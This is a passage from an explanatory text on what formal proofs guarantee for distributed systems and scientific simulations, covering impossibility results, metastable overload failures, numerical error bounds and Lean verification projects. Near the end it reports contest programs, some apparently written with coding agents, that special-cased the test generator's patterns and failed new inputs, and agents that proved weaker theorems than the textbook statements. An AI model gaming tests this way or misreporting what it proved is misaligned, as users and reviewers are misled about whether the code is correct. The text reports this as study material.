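The first step is to show that some starting state is open. Suppose none is. Both decisions must be possible, since otherwise the computers could always choose 0. So one starting state leads only to 0 and another only to 1. If we change the inputs of the first state to those of the second, one computer at a time, then at some point changing a single computer's input switches the outcome from 0 to 1. But if that computer crashes before sending anything, the others can't tell the states before and after the change apart, so they decide the same in both. At least one of those two states is therefore open, which contradicts the assumption.

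The second step is to show that the system can deliver any waiting message and still be in an open state, if necessary by delaying that message until some others have arrived. If instead delivering a certain message to computer P always settled the outcome, there would be two states, one step apart, where delivering it would settle the outcome on 0 in one and on 1 in the other.

- If a different computer takes the step between them, the step and the delivery don't affect each other. Their order makes no difference, so the outcomes can't differ.
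- If P takes the step, suppose P pauses just before it. The others have to decide without P, because it may have crashed. When P resumes, its next steps could still settle the outcome on either value, although the others have already decided. This is a contradiction.

Repeating the second step for each message in turn gives an endless run in which every message arrives, no computer crashes and nobody decides.

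Fischer and colleagues mention two ways around the result: realistic assumptions about timing, and protocols that only have to finish with probability 1. If an AI agent reports a proof that its protocol always decides under the theorem's conditions, the reviewer should look for an extra assumption or a mistake in the specification.

### Two replicas that cannot communicate

The CAP theorem is a similar result about stored data. Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 that a web service cannot be consistent, available and tolerant of network splits all at once. Gilbert and Lynch proved this in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. In their version, "consistent" means linearizable, and "available" means that every request to a working computer eventually gets a reply.

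For example, two replicas, A and B, both store x = 0 when the network between them fails. Ann sets x to 5 at A, which has to reply even though it can't reach B. Ben then reads x at B. B is in the same state as if nobody had written anything, so it returns 0, whereas a single store would have returned 5. The replicas can avoid this mismatch only if one of them doesn't reply, which makes the store unavailable.

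Clocks limit when this conflict matters, but they don't remove it. Without them, an always-available store can't guarantee linearizable answers even in runs where every message arrives, because B may have to answer before a slow message reaches it. If B has a clock and the maximum message delay is known, B can wait that long and then treat a missing message as lost. It then has to return old data only when the network has lost a message.

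### Safety always, progress when the network allows

Most consensus protocols keep their safety property however slow the network is, but guarantee progress only when the network is working well. One example is Raft, which Ongaro and Ousterhout designed to be easier to understand than Paxos (*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, 2014). According to Stanford's lecture notes *The Raft Consensus Algorithm*, Raft's safety property is that if one machine applies a command at some position in the log, no other machine applies a different command there. Raft's replicas should also keep working as long as a majority of them are up.

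If messages take longer to arrive than the replicas wait for their leader, the replicas may keep starting elections and execute no commands, though they still never disagree about the log. IronFleet's liveness theorem therefore assumes that, from some point on, a quorum runs fast enough and messages arrive in time. The theorem doesn't limit how late that point can come.

### When more than *f* replicas fail

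A protocol like Raft needs 2*f* + 1 replicas to survive *f* crashes, so five replicas can survive two. The *f* + 1 replicas that remain are just enough for a majority, and any two majorities share at least one replica because 2(*f* + 1) is more than 2*f* + 1.

Suppose each of the five replicas is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. Three or more are then down together about 0.001% of the time, or about five minutes a year. If faulty updates that reach all five at once also take the whole group down 0.1% of the time, that adds almost nine hours a year, and extra replicas would not reduce it. Replicas usually run the same code, so they also share its bugs. In Verdi, for example, one lagging replica could crash each new leader in turn.

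The number *f* also refers to a particular kind of fault. Suppose three replicas, A, B and C, store a write on A and B and confirm it to the customer. Then B's disk loses the write, and A crashes. B and C are a majority, so they carry on without the write. Only one replica has crashed, which is within the limit, but the proof also depends on disks keeping their data. Some protocols tolerate *f* replicas that behave arbitrarily, but they typically need 3*f* + 1 replicas, and a bug that all the replicas share can still make more than *f* of them faulty.

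If an operator deletes a table by mistake, every replica correctly carries out the deletion. The theorem still holds, but the team needs a backup to recover the data.

### An overload that outlasts its cause

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and clients send 800. A client that gets no reply within two seconds resends its request, then gives up after two more seconds without a reply. The server processes requests in order of arrival and can't detect when a client has given up.

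The server then stops for a while, perhaps because of a power problem, and comes back at full speed. What happens next depends on the length of the outage:

| | One-second outage | Five-second outage |
|---|---|---|
| Requests waiting when the server returns | 800 | 6,400, including 2,400 retries |
| Time from request to reply | At most 1 second | At least 4.6 seconds |
| Requests arriving per second afterwards | 800 | 1,600, because every client retries |
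| Queue | Empty after 4 seconds | Grows by 600 requests a second |

After the five-second outage, the server is always busy and every reply comes too late. The load returns to normal, but the system never recovers by itself. The team has to either reduce new requests to below 500 a second, so that the queue shrinks even though clients send each request twice, or throw away the whole queue.

IronFleet's liveness theorem would not rule out this failure, because it assumes that no replica in the quorum receives packets faster than it can handle them. Here the clients' own retries break that assumption.

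In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern and gave a common framework for it. They wrote that these failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict, and left open how to build systems that resist unknown ones. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper in a blog post but said it overstated the novelty of the problem, which was already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

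### Metastable failures in real services

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common these failures are. Their paper, *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, describes 22 at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the previous decade. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. Retries kept over half of the failures going. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' mistakes, such as faulty configurations. In over 55% of the cases, engineers had to reduce the load directly to recover.

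The reports often lacked detail, so the team had to judge which failures counted. Companies also publish reports mainly about severe incidents, so the sample provides little evidence of how often mild ones happen.

Many companies accept the risk because it saves money. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. But if the cache fails, the database gets ten times as many requests as it can handle.

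Garbage collection, the automatic clearing of unused memory, can also be a cause, as retries can. At Twitter, the team found a case in which it kept a service slow after the original problem had gone.

### Predicting metastable failures

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) analyses these failures mathematically, representing a system as units of work that flow between queues. In one example, a server handles three requests per round, and long waits cause up to three retries per round. Once ten requests are waiting, three retries replace the three completed requests in every round, so the queue stays full even if no new requests arrive.

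The paper proves that a metastable state requires a feedback loop. Without one, the output depends only on recent inputs, so the trigger eventually stops affecting it. The paper also gives a procedure for testing any state of a finite formal model. The procedure runs two copies of the model on the same inputs, one from the normal starting state and one from the state being tested, and checks for a repeating cycle in which their outputs differ.

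Not every feedback loop is harmful. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each part of a system is from normal, for example by the amount of excess work in its queue. Each part returns to normal on its own if its neighbours behave well. The paper proves that a metastable failure requires a cycle in which each part's attempt to recover can push the next part further from normal or stop it from recovering. In a retry storm, the clients' retries overload the server, and the server's replies to old retries don't help the clients. The paper also notes that a model checker could search for the harmful actions by examining pairs of parts.

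If there is a cycle, changing the order of work may be enough to break it. Suppose the server in the worked example handles first attempts before retries. After the five-second outage, 4,000 first attempts are waiting, and their number falls by 200 a second. The wait drops below two seconds within ten seconds of the server's return, so clients stop retrying. The retries already queued then use only spare capacity.

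The 2026 paper also covers an incident at a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers kept going up and down. The team designed a new server manager and used a formal model to prove that it recovers from a stated set of disturbances, but the proof does not cover the production code.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), by Amazon engineers and academic researchers, combines several methods. A fast mathematical calculation finds risky settings, then simulations and tests on real infrastructure check them. In the paper's example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and normally receives 5, with a time-out of 5 seconds and up to five retries. The load then rises to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. If the queue has room for 150 requests, the server does not recover in the simulated half-hour that follows, but it does if the queue has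 room for only 35. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds to clear, which is less than the time-out, while a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds.

The same failure occurred on real infrastructure, but the share of retries was 20% higher than in the simulation, and the team was still looking for the reason. Isaacs and colleagues say the calculations have little practical value until a test on the actual service confirms them.

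### Proving limits on waiting times

A proof can include a time limit if it assumes a limit on the load. For the server with a capacity of 1,000, suppose that:

- in any period of *t* seconds, clients send at most 1,500 + 800*t* new requests, which allows for a burst of 1,500;
- the server completes 1,000 requests a second whenever any are waiting.

If the queue was last empty *t* seconds ago, at most 1,500 + 800*t* requests have arrived since then, and the server has completed 1,000*t*, so at most 1,500 − 200*t* are left. No request therefore waits more than 1.5 seconds.

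Retries could break the first assumption, but the first retry can never happen. Before any retry, all requests are new, so the limit holds and no client waits the two seconds that would trigger a retry. Abadi and Lamport used the same kind of induction for the two programs that copy each other.

The result is a worst-case guarantee, but its assumptions are strong. A celebrity's post could break the first, and a five-second outage breaks the second. The server's speed also depends on its hardware and on whatever else is running, so the team has to measure it.

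*Queueing theory* replaces fixed limits with probabilities. In its simplest model, requests arrive independently at an average of 800 a second, and handling times vary randomly around an average of one millisecond. The average response time is then 1/(1,000 − 800) seconds, or 5 milliseconds. The probability that a request takes more than two seconds is e<sup>−400</sup>, or about 10<sup>−174</sup>, so in practice no client would retry. The calculation is correct, but it leaves out the outages and sudden bursts that start metastable failures. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard queueing models without retries have no metastable behaviour. In those models, the queue tends either to drain or to grow.

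*Probabilistic model checking* calculates probabilities for a formal model with many states and random steps. It can show, for example, that at least 99.9% of requests get a reply within two seconds, if the probabilities in the model are right. According to Alvaro and colleagues, the usual languages for writing such properties describe either the short term or the long-run average, so they can't express that a system stays stuck for a very long time but not forever. The team therefore defines a metastable failure by comparing how quickly the system enters a condition with how slowly it leaves.

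This lets them calculate average recovery times and how a remedy changes them. In one example, a server can handle 10 requests a second and receives 9.5. After a burst, its queue stays nearly full for at least ten minutes. If operators cut the load to 8 requests a second, the server recovers quickly.

To make the calculations manageable, the team tracks only the number of requests in the system and the number waiting to be retried. It then adjusts the rates until the results match a detailed simulation. In this example, the best-fitting time-out was 10.54 seconds, although the real setting was 9. The formal model is therefore an approximation, and its predictions can be wrong for workloads unlike the simulated ones. Size is also a problem, since the table of rates for just two connected servers has 16 trillion entries.

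Engineers can also estimate response times from random runs. Brooker and Desai describe adding probabilities to TLC to do this, which gives statistical estimates rather than a proof.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A *run-time monitor* is a program that watches a system while it runs. PObserve uses one to look for violations of the specification, but a monitor can also check the assumptions behind a proof. The team needs to decide in advance what the system should still guarantee if one of those assumptions fails.

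| Assumption | Sign that it has failed | What the system can still guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive within a known time | No acknowledgement by the deadline | Replicas never disagree, but clients may have to wait |
| A majority of replicas is up | The leader can't reach enough of them | Confirmed writes are safe, but the store accepts no new ones |
| Disks keep their data | A checksum doesn't match | The replica stops, and the others treat it as crashed |
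| The server can keep up with the load | The queue reaches its limit | Accepted requests get a prompt reply, and the rest get an error |

A limit of 1,000 waiting requests would be enough for the overloaded server to recover. When the server runs normally, no accepted request waits longer than a second, so its client doesn't retry. After the five-second outage, the server works through up to 1,000 old requests, then answers 1,000 requests a second on time. Only 800 new requests arrive each second, so the retries die out.

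Monitors can be wrong. A replica that misses a deadline may only be slow, so a protocol has to stay safe even if it wrongly declares the replica dead after a time-out. A monitor that acts on a wrong reading can also do damage, as when load balancers removed healthy machines during the DynamoDB outage.

The result of a check can also be out of date by the time a program acts on it, for example if the program stalls after confirming that it holds a lease. The fenced writes in Brooker's lease client still protect the data in that case, and a rejected write signals that the program must stop.

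Code that handles delays, failures and overload rarely runs, so mistakes in it can go unnoticed. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study of distributed systems in which 92% of catastrophic failures came from incorrect handling of nonfatal errors. They recommend causing faults on purpose to test this code. Amazon's online shop ran 733 such experiments before its Prime Day sale in 2024.

A store that keeps answering during a network split can still guarantee how soon reads will catch up after the network recovers. Gilbert and Lynch define one such guarantee, called *Delayed-t consistency*. In their design, a central computer numbers the writes and keeps resending each one until every replica has acknowledged it. During a split, a replica that can't reach the central computer answers with the newest value it has received from it. Once the network has gone longer than *t* without losing a message,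 every new read reflects all writes that finished before that period began. Suppose *t* is ten seconds, Ann writes 5 during a split, and the network recovers at 12:05:00. If no messages are lost after that, Ben may still read the old value at 12:05:03, but by 12:05:11 he gets 5 or something newer. The design requires clocks that run at the same rate and a known maximum delay for messages that arrive. It doesn't limit how long the split can last.

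## What can be proved about a simulation program

The epidemic program described earlier always keeps the total population constant, but it can still produce a negative number of susceptible people. Suppose β is 0.002, each step is one day, and there are 400 susceptible and 600 infected people. The program subtracts 0.002 × 400 × 600 = 480 from the susceptible group, which leaves −80 people. It adds the same 480 to the infected group, so the total doesn't change.

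A stronger theorem rules this out when the step h is small enough that hβN and hγ are both at most 1, where N is the total population. Under that condition, "S, I and R are never negative and add up to N" is an inductive invariant. In the example hβN is 2, so the theorem doesn't apply. Even when it does apply, it doesn't show that the program's results are close to the solution of the equations the program is meant to solve.

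For any simulation, one can try to prove answers to three questions:

- Does the code carry out the chosen algorithm?
- Does the algorithm approximate the equations, with an error that vanishes as the steps get smaller?
- How large is the error in a particular run?

Whether the equations describe the disease is a matter for observation.

### Euler's method and two bounds on its error

The epidemic program uses Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. We can try the method on a simpler equation, y' = −y, where y' is the rate at which y changes. This equation describes a quantity that decays, such as the amount of a drug in the bloodstream. If y starts at 1, the exact solution is e<sup>−t</sup>.

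With a step of 0.01, Euler's method subtracts 1% of y at each step. After 100 steps, at t = 1, y is 0.99<sup>100</sup> = 0.3660, while the exact value is 0.3679. The difference is the *discretisation error*, which comes from replacing continuous change with steps. Halving the step size roughly halves the error.

The standard proof of a bound on this error first shows that a single step from the exact solution is wrong by at most h²/2, or 0.00005. It then limits how much each of these errors can grow later. The only fact about the equation it uses for this is that two values that differ by d have rates of change that differ by at most d. This is also true of y' = y, where differences grow, so the proof allows every earlier error to grow by 1% per step. The total error is then at most 0.005 × (e<sup>t</sup> − 1).

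| Time | Euler's method | Exact value | Actual error | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3660 | 0.3679 | 0.0018 | 0.0086 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0067 | 0.0002 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.000043 | 0.000045 | 0.000002 | 110 |
| 20 | 0.0000000019 | 0.0000000021 | 0.0000000002 | 2.4 million |

The bound in the last row is true, and a proof checker would accept it, but it is too large to be useful. A better proof uses the fact that y' = −y makes differences shrink by 1% per step, so the errors add up to at most 0.00005 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.005, however long the simulation runs. A reader therefore needs to know the size of a proved error bound to judge whether it is useful.

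### Rounding

The calculation above assumes exact arithmetic. *Floating-point numbers* keep only a fixed number of significant digits (about 16 in the usual 64-bit format), so almost every operation on them introduces a small *rounding error*. Over 100 steps, these errors add up to less than a trillionth, which is negligible next to 0.0018.

Rounding can matter more as the steps get smaller. Suppose a programmer uses the 32-bit format, which keeps about 7 digits, and reduces the step to 0.00000001 for greater accuracy. The first step should give 0.99999999, but the nearest 32-bit number is 1. So y stays at 1 through all 100 million steps, and the program returns 1 instead of 0.3679. The theorem that Euler's method gets arbitrarily close to the true solution as the steps shrink still holds, but only for exact arithmetic.

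### Stiffness

If y decays a thousand times faster, the equation is y' = −1,000y. With a step of 0.01, Euler's method now subtracts ten times y, so each step multiplies y by −9. After ten steps the program returns about 3.5 billion, although the exact value is almost zero. The code implements Euler's method correctly, and the method approximates the equation as the steps shrink, but the results decay toward zero only if the step is below 0.002.

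Equations are *stiff* when a fast process forces the program to take tiny steps long after that process has settled. Models of cells are often stiff, because some reactions take milliseconds and others take hours. If the decay rate is 1,000 per second, simulating one hour takes at least 1.8 million steps, even if everything else changes slowly.

The usual remedy is an *implicit* method, which calculates the rate of change from the value at the end of the step. For this equation and step size, new y = old y − 10 × new y, so each step divides y by 11. With this method, y decays for any step size. But in a simulation with thousands of quantities, the program has to solve thousands of equations together at every step, and a proof about the simulation also has to cover the code that solves them.

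### A wave equation in C

The most complete proof of this kind concerns a C program that simulates a sound wave in one dimension. The program divides a line into evenly spaced points and calculates each point's next value from recent values at that point and its two neighbours. Information can therefore move by only one point per step. If the real wave moves further than that in one step, the program cannot simulate it correctly, however carefully the code is written.

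*Formal Proof of a Wave Equation Resolution Scheme* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proved in Coq that a numerical method for the wave equation converges to the exact solution. Mathematicians already knew this, but their proofs on paper did not spell out what "small enough" steps may depend on. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2011) extended the proof to a C program that implements the method, including its rounding errors.

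The final theorem gives an explicit bound on the sum of the discretisation and rounding errors, which is enough to answer all three questions for this program. Halving both the spacing and the time step reduces the discretisation error to about a quarter. According to *Trusting Computations* (2012), the program has a few tens of lines, but the proof took over 16,000 lines of Coq and several months of work. The theorem assumes that the exact solution is sufficiently smooth. It also covers only the C source code, so the compiler must still be trusted.

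Later researchers have tried to avoid repeating this work for every program. *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes* (2021) covers methods for linear equations whose error in a single step vanishes quickly enough as the steps shrink. It proves that such a method converges if and only if it keeps small errors from growing without limit. *Shock with Confidence* (2025) describes a program that writes C solvers for equations of fluids, shock waves and electromagnetism, together with proofs of properties such as stability. The program uses fixed symbolic rules and no language model. It could prove only some of the properties for the equations of gas flow, and the proofs don't cover the code for grids, parallel computing or files.

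### Ranges that contain the solution

Fabian Immler wrote a solver in Isabelle that returns a range of values instead of a single value, and the range is proved to contain the exact solution. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko et al., 2026) reports that the range accounts for both discretisation and rounding errors, and that the solver adjusts its own step sizes.

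The first step of y' = −y shows how such a range can be calculated. During this step, y stays between 0.99 and 1. Euler's error is h²/2 times some value that y takes during the step, so it lies between 0.0000495 and 0.00005. Adding this to Euler's result of 0.99 puts the exact solution between 0.9900495 and 0.99005. To allow for rounding, the program rounds the lower end down and the upper end up.

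In later steps the program starts from a range of values for y. If it calculates y − 0.01y by taking the worst case for each y separately, the range gets 1% wider at every step, although it should get 1% narrower. After 2,000 steps it would be as useless as the general bound. Immler's solver avoids this by using *affine arithmetic*, which records that both terms contain the same y.

A theorem about "the exact solution" also requires that exactly one solution exists. The equation y' = 2√y has at least two solutions that start at 0, y = 0 and y = t², and Euler's method computes only the first. Immler and Johannes Hölzl therefore proved in Isabelle that a differential equation has a unique solution under the standard conditions, as *Predicate Transformer Semantics for Hybrid Systems* (2019) describes.

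In his 2018 dissertation, Immler applied the solver to the Lorenz equations, a simplified three-equation model of air heated from below. The equations are *chaotic*, meaning nearby solutions quickly move apart. Differences grow on average by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time, so an error in the sixteenth digit reaches the first digit after about 40 units. No method that keeps 16 digits can compute a single solution accurately for much longer.

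One can still prove what all the solutions do together. In computer plots, they settle onto a butterfly-shaped set called the Lorenz attractor. In 1999, Warwick Tucker proved that this attractor exists and is chaotic. He divided a region into many small pieces and had a program calculate a range for where the solutions from each piece go next. The ranges showed that the solutions return to the region, and that the flow stretches the pieces enough to cause chaos. The proof depended on an unverified program, so Immler redid the calculations with his verified solver.

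Immler did not formalise the part of Tucker's proof that deals with solutions passing very close to the origin. These can take arbitrarily long to leave, so Tucker handled them with a separate argument on paper. Isabelle also translates the solver into ML before running it, so the translation and the ML compiler must also be trusted.

### Checking an answer instead of a program

Sometimes it is easier to prove that one answer is accurate than to verify the program that produced it. For example, *Verified Numerics to Solve Differential Equations* (Mehta, 2026) uses the equation f' = f(1 − f) to model a population that starts by filling half the available space and grows until it fills all of it. The theorem gives a particular polynomial with 22 coefficients and guarantees, regardless of how the coefficients were found, that the polynomial differs from the exact solution by at most 0.0143 for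 times between −2.5 and 2.5.

Fountoulakis and colleagues want to develop checks of this kind for linear algebra, and trace the idea to a 1948 paper by Turing. A check has to allow for *sensitivity*, which is how much small changes in a problem change its exact solution. For example, these two equations have the solution x = 1, y = 1:

- x + y = 2
- x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

Suppose a program returns x = 2, y = 0. This answer satisfies the first equation exactly and misses the second by only 0.0001, but both numbers are wrong by 1. A checker that substitutes the answer into the equations would accept it unless the checker also measured how sensitive the solution is to small changes in the equations.

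### Molecular energies in Lean

Tyler Josephson's group at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, verified a different kind of calculation, the energy of particles in a box. *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs* (Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes their program, LeanLJ. The program uses the Lennard-Jones formula, in which two particles attract each other at a distance and repel when they are very close. The box repeats in every direction, so a particle near the right edge also interacts with particles near the left edge.

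The team proved, among other things, that:

- a faster way of writing the energy formula is equivalent to the textbook version;
- wrapping a coordinate back into the box always gives a value within half a box length of the centre;
- a list of pairs for n particles has n(n − 1)/2 entries, for example 435 for 30 particles;
- a correction for distant particles equals the integral it is supposed to replace.

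All the theorems about energies and distances are about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A computer can't run a program that needs unlimited digits, so the team wrote each function for any type of number that supports the operations it needs. Lean can then prove theorems about the function with real numbers and run the same function with floating-point numbers. But floating-point arithmetic doesn't obey the same laws. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't exactly equal 0.3. If the faster formula produced larger rounding errors than the textbook one, nobody could tell from the theorems in LeanLJ.

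Ugwuanyi and colleagues list other mistakes that could go unnoticed. Someone could enter the wrong particle size, or link rounding of real numbers to a floating-point function that rounds 0.5 differently. During development, they sometimes ran a function they had written only for floating-point numbers, which the theorems don't cover. An early version also failed to read all the particles from a file, an error that tests caught but the proofs didn't.

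LeanLJ's results match published values from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for four collections of 30 to 800 particles. The team argues that its proofs make LeanLJ a more reliable benchmark than NIST's. That is reasonable for the formulas, but the evidence that the program reads files correctly and keeps rounding errors small comes from the comparison with NIST. LeanLJ calculates the energy of particles in fixed positions and doesn't yet move them, so the team has not had to deal with dividing time into steps. *LeanBET* (2026) applies a similar approach to calculating a material's surface area from how much gas sticks to it.

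### Gillespie's algorithm

A cell may contain only a few copies of some molecules, and chance then has a large effect. In the 1970s, Daniel Gillespie published an algorithm that simulates every reaction individually. Suppose a cell makes a protein at a rate of 10 molecules an hour, and each existing molecule breaks down at a rate of 1 per hour. If the cell has 20 molecules, the algorithm works as follows:

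1. Add up the rates of all possible events. Here there are 10 productions and 20 breakdowns an hour, or 30 events in total.
2. Draw a random waiting time with an average of 1/30 of an hour, or two minutes.
3. Choose the event at random in proportion to its rate. Production has a probability of 1/3 and breakdown 2/3.
4. Update the number of molecules to 21 or 19, and repeat.

The algorithm has no discretisation error, because it jumps from one event to the next with exactly the probabilities that the reaction rates imply. It assumes that the molecules are well mixed. A proof that the code implements the algorithm would show that the code's results have the right probabilities, under the environment assumption that the random numbers are random. Computers normally produce these numbers with a fixed formula, so the assumption is only approximately true.

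For large numbers of molecules, a differential equation describes the same process well. In this example it is n' = 10 − n, which settles at 10 molecules. Chen and Huang (2026) prove three versions of a theorem by Thomas Kurtz that makes this approximation precise, in *Ripple*, a Lean library written mostly by AI agents. In one version, the average squared gap between the random process and the equation's solution, measured in concentrations, is at most a constant divided by the number of molecules, so quadrupling the number of molecules halves the limit on the typical gap.

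This holds only over a fixed period. An equation can predict that a small animal population stays steady forever, while in the random version the population eventually dies out by chance. To connect the two in the long run, Chen and Huang must also assume, without proof, that the random process doesn't stray at late times.

### How many random runs are enough

One run of Gillespie's algorithm produces only one possible history. Estimating the probability that a cell runs out of the protein within a day requires running the program many times and counting how often that happens. *Statistical model checking* does this for any property that a program can test on a single run, and gives the estimate with an error margin and a confidence level.

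Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of runs. For the estimate to be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

*n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)*

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence, this is ln(200)/0.0002, or about 26,500 runs. Halving the error quadruples the number of runs, so an error of 0.005 requires about 106,000. Raising the confidence to 99.9% while keeping the error at 0.01 requires only about 38,000. A more complicated cell doesn't require more runs, although each run may take longer.

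An error margin of 0.01 is of little use for rare events. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, an estimate of zero is within the margin. If the event never happens in 26,500 independent runs, a different calculation puts its probability below about 1 in 5,700 with 99% confidence.

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent runs and a number of runs chosen in advance. Suppose a team splits the 26,500 runs evenly among 100 computers but accidentally starts every computer's random numbers from the same point. All the computers then produce the same 265 histories, and the guaranteed error is 0.1 instead of 0.01. The inequality, which is proved in Fountoulakis and colleagues' Lean library, is still true, but the environment assumption is false.

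### Solvers that exchange data at intervals

A simulation of a whole cell may use one solver for the chemistry of nutrients, another for making proteins and a third for copying DNA. These solvers often run separately and exchange results at fixed intervals, which adds error even if every solver is perfect.

Suppose one process supplies 10 units of a nutrient per minute, and another consumes it at a rate per minute equal to the amount present. Together they keep the amount steady at 10. But suppose each process has its own solver, and the solvers take turns simulating a whole minute while ignoring the other process. The first adds 10 units. The second then calculates the decay exactly, leaving 1/e of the total, about 37%. With repeated turns, the amount ends up alternating between 15.8 after each supply step and 5.8 after each consumption step. If the solvers exchange results every 0.1 minutes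 instead, it alternates between 10.5 and 9.5.

Running the solvers side by side can be worse. If a cell has 100 molecules of fuel and two solvers each use 80 during the same interval, the cell ends up with −60. The program can divide the fuel between the solvers in advance, but then the result depends on the split.

In assume-guarantee terms, each solver's error bound assumes that its inputs stay constant during the interval, but no other solver guarantees this. Proving an error bound for the whole simulation requires replacing that assumption with a limit on how fast the inputs can change, then calculating how much error the changes cause and whether later steps magnify it. Solvers that are accurate on their own can also become unstable when coupled, as Euler's method did when its step was too long.

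### Scientific code written by AI agents

AI agents now write fast numerical programs, and they write proofs about numerical methods, but researchers have mostly done these two things separately.

In summer 2026, GPU MODE, a community of programmers who write code for graphics processors, held contests for fast linear algebra. One task was *QR factorisation*, which splits a table of numbers into two simpler ones and is a common step in solving many equations at once. The organisers invited entries from people and their agents. The winning program was 107 times as fast as the baseline, which used a standard routine from the chip maker NVIDIA.

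Fountoulakis and colleagues tested the five best entries on new inputs, using the contest's own input generator and checker. All five had passed every accuracy test in the contest. The winner failed 155 of the 1,050 new tests, and the others failed 46, 327, 3 and 357. The baseline passed them all. Four of the five programs had special code for patterns that the generator produces. One of these checked four tables in a batch and, if they fitted a certain pattern, processed only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

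At least one of the five entries came from someone who was new to QR and used coding agents, but Fountoulakis and colleagues don't say how much of the code in the other entries came from agents. The contest also rewarded speed, so people working without agents might have taken the same shortcuts. Even so, the result shows that a simulation could pass its tests and contain a solver that fails on slightly different data.

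The same team is building VSCL, a Lean library of numerical analysis, with agents writing the proofs. A keyword search of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, found only 13 numerical analysis results among about 182,000 theorems and lemmas. VSCL has 1.7 million lines and includes material from all 28 chapters of a standard textbook on rounding errors. In a test with 60 statements from research papers, an agent proved every statement on every attempt, with or without the library. When the library contained one relevant result, access to it cut the average time by 57%.

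VSCL's error bounds assume that no number becomes too large or too small for the computer to store. Nobody has yet connected the bounds to compiled programs such as the contest entries, but as a step toward that, the team plans to test programs against the proved bounds. A program that exceeds a bound when the bound's assumptions hold must be faulty, but a program may stay within the bound and still be poor, because worst-case bounds are often very loose.

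Agents can also prove the wrong theorem about a numerical method. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, had agents translate a textbook on solving differential equations into Lean. The agents translated and proved 84 of its 175 statements. A language model judged 95 of the translations and found that 40, or 42%, did not match the textbook's statement. One theorem was about matrices of any size, but the agents had proved it only for sizes 1 to 7. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because two experts who rechecked ten of the negative verdicts disagreed with two.

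Translating mathematics into Lean also exposes mistakes in the original. Chen and Huang's agents found that a published method for designing chemical reactions relied on a quantity staying between 0 and 1, although it can briefly overshoot. They fixed the method by adding a reaction that keeps the quantity within range.

*BEACONS* (2026) trains neural networks to solve equations for fluids and similar systems, using data from formally verified solvers. A network trained on correct data can still give wrong answers for new inputs, so the project also aims to provide machine-checkable bounds on the networks' errors.

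Some scientists are starting to use agents to check their own work. *Transmission representation of the Josephson free energy beyond the short-junction limit* (2026), a paper on superconductors, used an agent to formalise its mathematics in Lean. The project has about 33,000 lines of Lean for 1,000 lines of numerical code. A script prints the paper's equations from the statements Lean has checked, which makes copying mistakes less likely, but nobody has verified the script. The theorems also start from a simplified description of the wires on either side of the junction. The step from real, very long wires to that description remains unproved.

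## Whether a correct simulation predicts a living system

An epidemic program can have proofs of its code and its numerical accuracy, but it can forecast a real outbreak only if its equations, with their values of β and γ, describe the disease.

### Two correct programs that disagree

Suppose two teams each have such a program. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is susceptible, so each infected person infects about βN others a day. Infected people recover at a rate of γ a day. The first team sets βN to 0.5 and γ to 0.2, and the second sets them to 0.4 and 0.1. In both programs infections grow at a rate of 0.3 a day, so ten infected people become about 670 in two weeks.

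| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate per day | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Recovery rate per day | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reproduction number | 2.5 | 4 |
| Immunity threshold | 60% | 75% |
| Largest share infected at the same time | 23% | 40% |

The *reproduction number*, R, is how many people one infected person infects when everybody else is susceptible. It equals the infection rate divided by the recovery rate. Infections fall once the immune share of the population exceeds the immunity threshold, which is 1 − 1/R.

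If the government gives a perfect vaccine to 65% of the population, the first program predicts that infections will then shrink by about 2.5% a day, while the second predicts that they will grow by about 4% a day. Both programs are free of bugs and fit the early data.

Counting new cases doesn't reliably distinguish the two programs, because health authorities rarely know what share of infections they detect. The first program with a 40% detection rate predicts the same number of reported cases as the second with a 50% rate. Their predictions diverge only slowly as the epidemic continues. When a fifth of the population has been infected, the growth rates are 0.20 and 0.22 a day, a difference that is hard to see in noisy data.

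A parameter is *identifiable* from some kind of data if only one value fits. Early case counts identify the difference between the infection and recovery rates but neither rate on its own. But if doctors follow patients and find that they stay infectious for five days on average, the recovery rate is 0.2 per day, which rules out the second program.

That conclusion still depends on the equations. Suppose people become infectious an average of four days after infection, a delay that neither program includes. With the same five infectious days and the same early growth, the reproduction number would be 5.5 and the immunity threshold 82%. The first program would fit the case counts and the patient study, but the vaccination campaign would fail.

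### Why nobody can prove a scientific model true

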